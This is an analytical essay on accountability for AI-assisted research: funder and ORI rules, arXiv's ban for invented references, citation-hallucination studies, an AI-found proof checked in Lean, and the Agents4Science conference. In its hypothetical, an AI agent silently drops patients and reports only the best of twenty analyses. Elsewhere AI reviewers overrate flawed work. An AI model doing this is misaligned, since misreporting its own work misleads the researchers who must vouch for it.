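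Investigators may also have to reconsider what counts as a sign of intent. ORI's guide to states of mind lists falsifications that all support the researcher's hypothesis as one such sign. Leaving out the forty patients made the drug look better, so a committee might suspect that somebody had picked them for that reason. But the agent could have excluded every incomplete record by the same rule, and the result would then favour the drug because more people stopped taking it. The committee would need the agent's code or logs to find out which happened.

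### Whether the regulation encourages checking

Because recklessness requires a known risk, a scientist who trusts her AI agent completely has a better defence than one who doubts it and publishes anyway. Automation bias can therefore help to excuse the errors it causes. A cynical researcher might even decide not to check the agent's work, to avoid learning of a risk.

Guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) gives researchers a reason to check their work. *Honest Error* (2025) recommends that committees consider whether the researcher took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and can explain how the mistake happened. A dated note recording that the biologist compared the patient counts would help her if somebody later found a different error, such as the wrong statistical test.

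These questions about process are the kind a helpful statistician would ask, but they come very late. An allegation can arrive six years after the paper, or later if the biologist keeps citing the disputed results for her own benefit.

Federal findings of research misconduct are rare. ORI reported two misconduct cases in 2025 and three in 2021, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. These figures somewhat understate the risk, because some investigations end without a published finding and universities can punish conduct that falls outside the federal definition. Even so, fear of a federal investigation gives a busy scientist little reason to spend two days on a full check.

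### British and European rules

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, allows more use of AI in funding applications than NIH does. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* prohibits applicants from using AI to generate an application, or sections of one, "without human involvement". An applicant who has AI draft a section and then revises it might satisfy UKRI but break NIH's rule.

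UKRI expects applicants to be open about substantial uses of AI, such as analysing data or writing code. This could include the biologist's use of an AI agent to analyse the pilot results she cites to justify her trial. Assessors must ignore whether she used AI, so she has less reason to hide it than she might have with a journal. But they can't treat her disclosure as a reason to examine the pilot results more closely.

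If an institution upholds an allegation of misconduct involving AI in an application, UKRI may bar the researcher from applying again, remove them from a project or reclaim unspent money from the institution. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, a policy of the large charity Wellcome, requires applicants to declare their use of AI, with some exceptions. Both funders' AI policies concern proposals. For the research itself, UKRI relies on its general policy on good research practice.

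In October 2026, UKRI began adopting eight measures for assessing grants, including in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards. Applicants may not use AI during interviews, so they have to explain their plans themselves. Expecting an interview gives them a reason to understand what they submit, which is close to the accountability that worked in some experiments. But an interview about a planned trial can't show whether the scientist will later check the results.

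The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) cover research itself as well as funding. The fourth version, from October, makes researchers "ultimately responsible for scientific output" and holds both researchers and their institutions accountable. It also adds guidance on AI agents, which the Commission announced in *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). An earlier update advised researchers to verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*. But the guidelines are non-binding, so a scientist who ignores them breaks no rule unless her funder or university has adopted them.

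### Who has to check a funded analysis

Neither NIH's notice and reminders nor UKRI's AI policy requires a named person to verify an analysis that AI performed, or to keep a record of the check. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) leaves the details to universities, and it confirmed when it announced its guidance that they don't need to have a policy on AI. Ankura notes that ORI doesn't specify which AI materials researchers should keep.

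Some universities go further. The University of Arizona requires researchers to verify all results, including those from AI, and tells them to keep every chat log in case somebody questions the work. A log could show that the biologist asked her agent how many patients it had excluded, that it answered, and that she asked nothing more. If she compared the tables herself, the log would not record it, so she would need a separate note.

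None of these funders offers evidence that its rules make researchers check more carefully. UKRI could test this with its partner, the UK Metascience Unit, which already runs experiments on how to award grants. UKRI could randomly choose half of a set of AI-assisted projects and require each to name someone who will compare the results with the raw data. Independent analysts could then rerun every analysis. If 10 percent of projects without this requirement contained a serious error and the requirement halved that rate, the experiment would need about 430 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

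Spector-Bagdady makes a legal argument for more specific rules in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*. She expects AI to increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and points out that it is hard to establish afterwards what went wrong and what the researcher intended. She proposes setting accepted standards in advance for how researchers use AI.

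Such standards would change the case of the forty patients. The University of Arizona notes that funders' policies help define a field's accepted practices. If NIH warned grant holders that AI agents sometimes drop patients, and required a named person to compare the counts, skipping the comparison would depart from accepted practice. The warning would also be evidence that the biologist knew of the risk. She would find it much harder to call the missing patients an honest error, and she would know this before she opened the agent's results.

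## arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI output

The preprint server arXiv can ban an author for a year over a single reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A university investigating misconduct needs much more evidence, because it has to establish what the researcher knew.

arXiv hosts nearly 3 million papers in physics, astronomy, quantitative biology, economics and other fields, according to Physics Today. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is serious research on a suitable subject, but they don't review it as a journal would.

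On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in posts on X, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. His examples were references the model had invented and comments it had left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers.

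arXiv looks for such papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report any that get through. A section chair has to confirm the moderator's evidence before arXiv imposes the ban, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal.

Dietterich wrote that after the year ends, arXiv will take a banned author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. The blog Economist Writing Every Day called this essentially a lifetime ban from using arXiv for preprints. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder condition to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can request reinstatement when the year ends, and arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed papers, typically three, only in some cases.

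arXiv regards all this as enforcement of an existing rule, since its policy already made each author fully responsible for the whole paper, however they had produced it. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had punished breaches of its code of conduct before, but had only recently adopted standard penalties for misusing AI. It was publicising them to deter people. Publicity matters because accountability seems to work best on people who know about it before they commit themselves. FlowingData reasonably suggested that arXiv should put the penalty on its own website and not just on X.

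The ban is also unusual because it punishes authors for not checking rather than for being wrong, so a physicist who checks everything and still publishes a false result would not be banned.

### Ten authors or three thousand

arXiv normally holds all of a paper's authors jointly responsible, so one person's invented reference can get ten people banned. This applies only to those who agreed to be authors. Adding someone without their knowledge is itself serious misconduct, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, and arXiv would generally refer it to the institutions concerned.

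arXiv treats teams of thousands differently. It leaves the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main penalty. arXiv still flags that person for close inspection and may suspend them too. Sigurðsson said that this had happened several times, and that outsiders had also listed whole collaborations as authors without telling them.

The exception makes sense because diffusion of responsibility is hard to avoid in a team that large. Few of 3,000 physicists will feel that checking reference 112 is their job. Tracing the fault to one member has an advantage similar to that of the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the monitoring experiments. An ordinary paper with ten authors has no such arrangement.

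Even so, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the rate of invented references falls sharply as the number of authors rises. Perhaps a second or third author notices that a cited paper doesn't exist, which would mean that extra checkers help despite any loafing. But larger teams may include more experienced people or rely less on AI for their references, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

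### How common invented references are

Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles have no match because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, then rose sharply. The researchers count the excess over the earlier level as invented, so they can estimate how many references are invented but can't identify which ones.

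| Collection | Contents | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics, computing and other fields | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

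If these trends lasted until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most were not in worthless papers full of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about one paper in 28. The share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points.

This makes Dietterich's main argument look a little too strong. He wrote that if authors have clearly not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper", and asked Nature what else such authors were failing to check. Some evidence supports him, since manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted. But a physicist who let a chatbot complete her bibliography may still have taken her measurements carefully.

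The Next Web's article on the ban also gives a figure of one paper in 277, which comes from biomedicine, not arXiv. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published it in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one paper that did not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

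Reports differ on which papers Topaz and his colleagues examined. Retraction Watch says they were indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, while The Next Web mentions PubMed Central, a separate archive of full papers. NZ Optics' *fake citations abound in medical literature* specifies PubMed Central's Open Access collection. That fits best with HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, which reports that the researchers extracted the references from full texts.

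One in 277 is probably too low even for those papers. The researchers checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which excluded 23 percent of them. An invented paper has no genuine number, so the excluded references may have included many invented ones. The researchers found 4,046 invented references in just over three years of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Some of the references in that estimate may be to real papers with garbled titles, but probably not most.

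The Lancet audit also illustrates why arXiv can't leave the decision to software. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the audit's automated system had a precision of 91 percent, so about nine in every hundred references it flagged were not fabricated. That error rate is acceptable in a survey but too high for deciding whom to ban.

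### Forty references and an analysis script

Suppose the biologist posts a paper on arXiv with forty references and a long analysis script, both produced by her AI agent. Fear of the ban gives her enough reason to check the agent's work if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *q* is the probability that the unchecked work contains a serious fault, and *d* is the probability that arXiv would detect that fault and ban her for it. *L* is the harm the ban would do her, and *c* is the effort required for a check that would remove the fault. The product *q* × *d* is her risk of a ban if she doesn't check.

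The figures below are illustrative. They assume that she would give up 200 hours of work to avoid a ban.

| | Confirming that forty cited papers exist | Checking the whole script |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 40 minutes | 16 hours |
| Chance of a serious fault (*q*) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that arXiv detects it and bans her (*d*) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss if she doesn't check (*q* × *d* × *L*) | 4 hours | 14 seconds |

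The 20 percent figure has some basis in the data. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references get past arXiv's moderators, which means the moderators stop about 21 percent. But moderators can reject a paper without banning its authors, and may reject it for reasons unrelated to the invented references.

Under these assumptions, she should certainly look up the references. Checking them would still be worthwhile if arXiv caught and punished only one such paper in thirty. Anyone can find out that a cited paper doesn't exist by searching for it, without knowing her field or having her data.

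The script is different because a wrong analysis is rarely incontrovertible evidence that she left AI output unchecked. If her agent treated repeated measurements as independent, a moderator would need the trial protocol to notice, and even then she might have made the mistake herself after careful thought. Even if arXiv detected every serious fault in every script and banned the author each time, her expected loss would rise only to 4 hours, far less than the 16 she would need for the check. She would have to lose more than 800 hours to a ban before avoiding it was enough reason to check the script.

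The ban also gives her no reason to read the papers she cites, because citing a real paper that doesn't support her claim wouldn't normally get her banned. She can check that the papers exist in forty minutes, but checking whether they support her claims might take ten hours. If the ban is her only motive, she will stop once she knows they exist.

Having co-authors weakens even the case for checking the references. If an author thinks there is a probability *r* that somebody else has already looked them up, her expected loss falls to (1 − *r*) × 4 hours, which is less than 40 minutes once *r* exceeds five sixths. Ten authors could each be 90 percent sure that one of the others had checked, and each could sensibly decide not to check.

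### What has happened since May

The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, writes that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references. It doesn't say how many authors were banned, so others can only guess how likely a ban is.

Submissions have kept rising from the roughly 30,000 a month that arXiv received between March and July. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 in September, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It also allows no more than three active submissions at a time, according to Gault (2026). Dietterich blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

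The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported an even higher total of 42,152 submissions in October.

These totals don't show that the ban has failed. Many of the extra papers may be honest work that AI helped people finish sooner, and there might have been more bad papers without the ban. A better test would be to repeat the study by Zhao and colleagues, whose arXiv data end in August 2025, on papers posted since the announcement. If invented references became rarer on arXiv but not on servers without a similar ban, the threat of a ban would probably be part of the reason.

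### Too many cases to punish

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that thousands of papers a year would qualify for the ban, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He argues that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv punishes only a few.

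The numbers support his first point. If one submission in 28 still contains an invented reference, more than 1,400 of September's submissions did. Fewer than 300 moderators, all volunteers, already handle about 1,000 papers a day. Dietterich says that arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models, but that they are far from ready.

His second point is less certain. On the illustrative figures above, punishing one case in thirty, or about 50 a month, would be enough to make looking up references worthwhile. That would be a lot of work, but not obviously impossible. Authors would also have to believe the risk was that high, so arXiv could strengthen the deterrent by publishing the number of bans.

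Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that provides AI peer review, objected in Nature that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't justify allowing the work on arXiv, and that platforms need to cooperate.

### Harsh on newcomers and bystanders

Many people think a year is too long for one bad reference. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared the offence to speeding and said it should not mean "the death penalty". Anna Abalkina, who campaigns for research integrity, supports the ban because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of manuscripts. She adds that other authors can appeal. Sigurðsson has also written that the ban is largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly submitting very poor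 work.

Newcomers will probably bear most of the punishment. Among arXiv papers with invented references, the last-named author had published 62 percent fewer papers by 2022 than the last-named author of a comparable paper, and nearly a third had published none. Early-career researchers may know the literature less well and may need preprints more to get a job. The peer-review requirement could matter more to them than the one-year ban, because a journal can take many months to accept a paper.

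That requirement is also a poor test of whether they have started checking. Zhao and colleagues tracked bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Conferences miss them too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. The most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, accepted more than 100 such papers for its main conference and a companion volume. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of another 53 such papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A conference that notices the invented references in time can reject the paper, but its authors then lose one publication rather than a year's access to arXiv.

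Vitomir Kovanovic, who studies learning and technology at Adelaide University, argues in ScienceAlert that it is harsh to ban dozens of specialists because one of them included an invented reference, though he accepts that two or three authors can each answer for a whole paper. arXiv's exception for very large collaborations partly addresses his concern, but Sigurðsson described it only for teams of thousands, so a paper with forty authors may not qualify. arXiv could ask teams of that size to declare in advance who had checked the references, and ban that person first.

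Kovanovic also notes that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for weak evidence or illogical arguments. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) nevertheless thinks the ban is obviously a good idea. One defence of the narrow rule is that moderators can prove a reference is invented without deciding whose physics is right.

### Clean references without more reading

Better software may soon make the rule easy to satisfy. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and concluded that the tools almost never invent papers, because they retrieve real ones and verify each citation with ordinary code. Kovanovic suggests that AI check reference lists and people examine only the suspicious entries. An author could run such a tool in a minute and avoid the ban without opening any of the cited papers.

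Removing invented references is still worthwhile because readers waste time looking for them, and Zhao and colleagues found that growing numbers now appear in Google Scholar, where other authors may copy them. But the researchers think that citing real papers for claims they don't contain is more common and harder to detect, and Tay found that this problem remains even with the better tools.

The ban would also become less useful for finding careless authors. A moderator who finds an invented reference can currently infer that nobody looked up that paper, and perhaps that nobody checked the analysis either. Once software removes such references automatically, the biologist's paper could still be missing forty patients, but its forty references would all be genuine, and arXiv would have no grounds to ban her.

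## A proof found by AI and a conference for AI authors

Journals, funders and arXiv assume that authors can check what an AI produced for them. That becomes less certain as AI does more of the research. In October 2026, two computer scientists published a proof that an AI model had found, and took full responsibility for it. A year earlier, a conference had accepted papers only if an AI system was the lead author.

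### Two authors and a proof they did not find

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster algorithms for two classic problems. 3SUM is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and APSP is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and the new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

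For a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead. Nobody could confirm the result by timing a program, so the only way to verify it is to check the proof.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams state on the first page that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the main algorithm. They describe their own work as understanding, simplifying, strengthening and extending it, and they "take full responsibility for this paper". They do not list Claude as an author, which fits most journals' ban on AI authors.

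A closing section explains how this happened. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind them. It produced 16 million tokens (fragments of words) without human input. In September, Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two authors under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.

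The authors were unusually well placed to check the proof. They had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success, so they probably knew where such a proof was likely to fail. They kept the core of the algorithm but changed its presentation and numerical parameters. They also replaced one of the model's arguments with published results and derived a new version that answers queries one at a time. A gap would be hard to miss while reworking a proof this thoroughly, although they also used Claude to check mathematical details.

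After the authors had finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to translate the main results into Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean's software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The translation covers the results on 3SUM and shortest paths and everything they depend on. The list of certified results does not include the version that answers queries, which the authors derived themselves, so readers must rely more on the authors for that result.

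The authors probably couldn't check one claim in the paper, that the model worked without human input. They weren't there and presumably learned this from Anthropic. If the claim were wrong, the theorem would still be true, but the paper would have given the model too much credit.

### A conference with AI lead authors

Agents4Science 2025 was a one-day online conference on 22 October 2025. Its organisers complained in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that existing norms encouraged researchers to hide AI's contributions. At their conference, AI authorship was "not only allowed but required".

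Agents4Science required the AI to do the core work, including the coding, the figures and the writing. People could offer ideas, check the output and give feedback, but had to document what they contributed. The organisers also welcomed papers written without any human input, so a paper could be submitted without anyone having checked it. They expected errors and wanted to study them, and they made all papers and reviews public.

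*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI models reviewed the other 253, and a human expert read only the 79 with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48.

Authors had to state how much of the hypothesis, experiments, data analysis and writing AI had done. For each stage, they chose one of four categories, from at least 95 percent human to at least 95 percent AI. The most common answer, in 23 percent of submissions, was at least 95 percent AI at every stage. Only 15 percent of accepted papers gave that answer, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. With so few accepted papers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every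 stage was almost the same among all submissions (57 percent) and accepted papers (55 percent).

People contributed more to the hypotheses and design, and left more of the data analysis and writing to AI. The biologist divides her work the same way. The categories would show that her agent did the analysis, but not whether she had checked it.

The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every cited paper. It found a match for every reference in only 111 of the 253 submissions. The other 142 did not necessarily contain invented references, because some of the unmatched ones may have been real but obscure. Authors also complained of invented references, as well as faulty code and exaggerated findings. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

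The AI reviewers caught some errors, such as a statistic that differed between a paper's text and its table. But one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, called a paper "technically flawless" when the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones. On a six-point scale, Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by 2.7 points on average, while the other two models' scores differed by about one.

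Some human co-authors did check carefully. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* describes a study of car towing in San Francisco by the economist Min Min Fong and her team. Their AI kept giving the wrong date the city began to waive towing fees. Fong found the mistake by looking up the original source.

### Blame without control

It seems unfair to blame a person for an error she had no real chance of preventing, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this happens regularly when people work with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

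Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident.

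In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane themselves. It hit the ocean just over four minutes later. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems rather than flying by hand. The computer had ignored the most extreme sensor readings, so the stall warning had stopped, and it came back on when one of the pilots correctly lowered the nose. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

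Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be, and she doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. If a journal makes the biologist fully responsible for her agent's analysis, readers may likewise overlook the company that built the agent and the lab head who gave her one afternoon to review its work.

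She might lack the time or statistical skill for a full check, or access to the raw data, for example if a drug company keeps it. Giving her more of the blame would not fix any of these problems. Yet people in the bank studies blamed a human more when the teammate was an AI.

### Whether someone who can't check should sign

Unlike a pilot in mid-flight, an author can refuse to put her name on the work. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that responsible authors need "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own part of a paper, and that approving the final version is not enough. Authors don't have to be able to produce the result themselves, but they must evaluate it in a way that suits the task, for instance by testing code or reading a cited source. It follows that people who can't evaluate a claim this way shouldn't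 sign for it.

Several journal editors took a similar view at a statistics conference in August 2026. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), they repeatedly ask whether authors understood and verified the work and could answer for every claim in it. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) also expects scientists to oversee their agents and answer questions about the research afterwards.

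Mirończuk discusses Levy's objection that in large collaborations nobody can answer for the whole paper, even when no AI is involved. Mirończuk therefore asks contributors to answer only for their own parts. This might leave some claims with nobody to answer for them, but a team that had to put a name beside each claim would find those claims before publication.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams meet this standard for the mathematics. They had the skill and the complete proof, and nothing suggests they had to accept Anthropic's offer. If the proof had contained an error, it would have been fair to blame them for missing it. They also knew in advance that other experts would examine such a surprising result, which is close to the kind of accountability that improved judgement in the laboratory.

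A paper written without human input would fail the test, because its lead author can't answer for anything and nobody else is required to. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that invented references require "careful checking by human co-authors", although the conference's rules had made such checks optional. It would be fair to blame a co-author for an invented reference, which takes a minute to look up, but much less fair to blame someone who suggested the topic for a subtle fault in thousands of lines of the agent's code. That person would be in the position Elish describes, though the stakes were low at a conference that expected errors.

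Authors could also admit that nobody fully understands the work. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an internal Claude model's solution to another famous problem. It appeared on the website Hexagon three weeks after the 3SUM paper and lists only Anthropic as its author. Labels above the abstract describe the text as primarily AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts".

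| | Named authors | What people say about their part | Checks besides the authors' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Two people | They understood and reworked the proof, and take full responsibility | Lean, for the main results |
| Anthropic | A company | People understand some parts | Lean |
| Agents4Science | An AI system first, with or without people | How much of each stage AI did | AI reviewers, and a human expert for 79 of 253 papers |

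The label on the 3-SAT paper is accurate, and readers don't need a person to vouch for every step because Lean has checked the proof. A drug trial published with the same label would be of little use to a doctor, since no comparable program could verify the analysis.

Refusing to sign can also harm a researcher's career. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, argues that rules work only if incentives make responsible behaviour "viable and rewarding". If the biologist's contract ends in the spring and she needs this paper to get another job, telling her not to sign still makes her suffer for the laboratory's lack of time. The rule is fair only if her employer gives her time to check or lets her decline without penalty.

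An author who can defend a claim may not have checked it. A good statistician could explain why a regression should allow for repeated measurements without having opened the code to see whether the one in the paper does. The statistician needs the ability to check, but something still has to prompt them to use it.

### Why a proof is easier to answer for than an analysis

A complete proof contains or cites everything a reader needs to check it, so an expert can go through it line by line without knowing who found it or how. But Lan Wang, one of the editors on the statistics panel, warned that AI can write a confidently worded proof with an error that both authors and reviewers miss. Another panellist, Paul Albert, worried that an AI checker might repeat the first AI's mistake. Lean largely avoids that problem because it checks each step against fixed rules instead of relying on an AI's opinion.

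People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) reports a gap between the two in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. But comparing the two statements takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

An analysis depends on facts that its code doesn't contain. Fong's code could have run without error even with the wrong date for the towing rule. No program could detect from the cleaned table alone that patients were missing from the biologist's data.

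The history of an analysis also matters in a way that the history of a proof does not. Claude may have tried hundreds of dead ends in its 16 million tokens, but this has no bearing on whether the final proof is valid. Suppose instead that the biologist's drug does nothing, and that her agent tries twenty ways of excluding patients and adjusting for age before reporting the one that looks best. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

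1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5 percent. Every line of the reported analysis might be correct, and the biologist could rerun the code and get the same answer. She would discover the problem only if she knew about the other nineteen attempts.

Mark Glickman raised the same difficulty on the statistics panel, after an audience member described consulting many AI models in about a hundred exchanges and being unable to reconstruct them all. Albert recommended disclosing this general pattern. This disclosure is honest, but readers can't correct a p value without knowing the number of attempts.

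The biologist could avoid much of this by writing down the main analysis before her agent sees the results and having the computer save every version the agent runs. She would then have a short plan to compare with the code and a record of any departures from it, though she would still have to count the patients herself.
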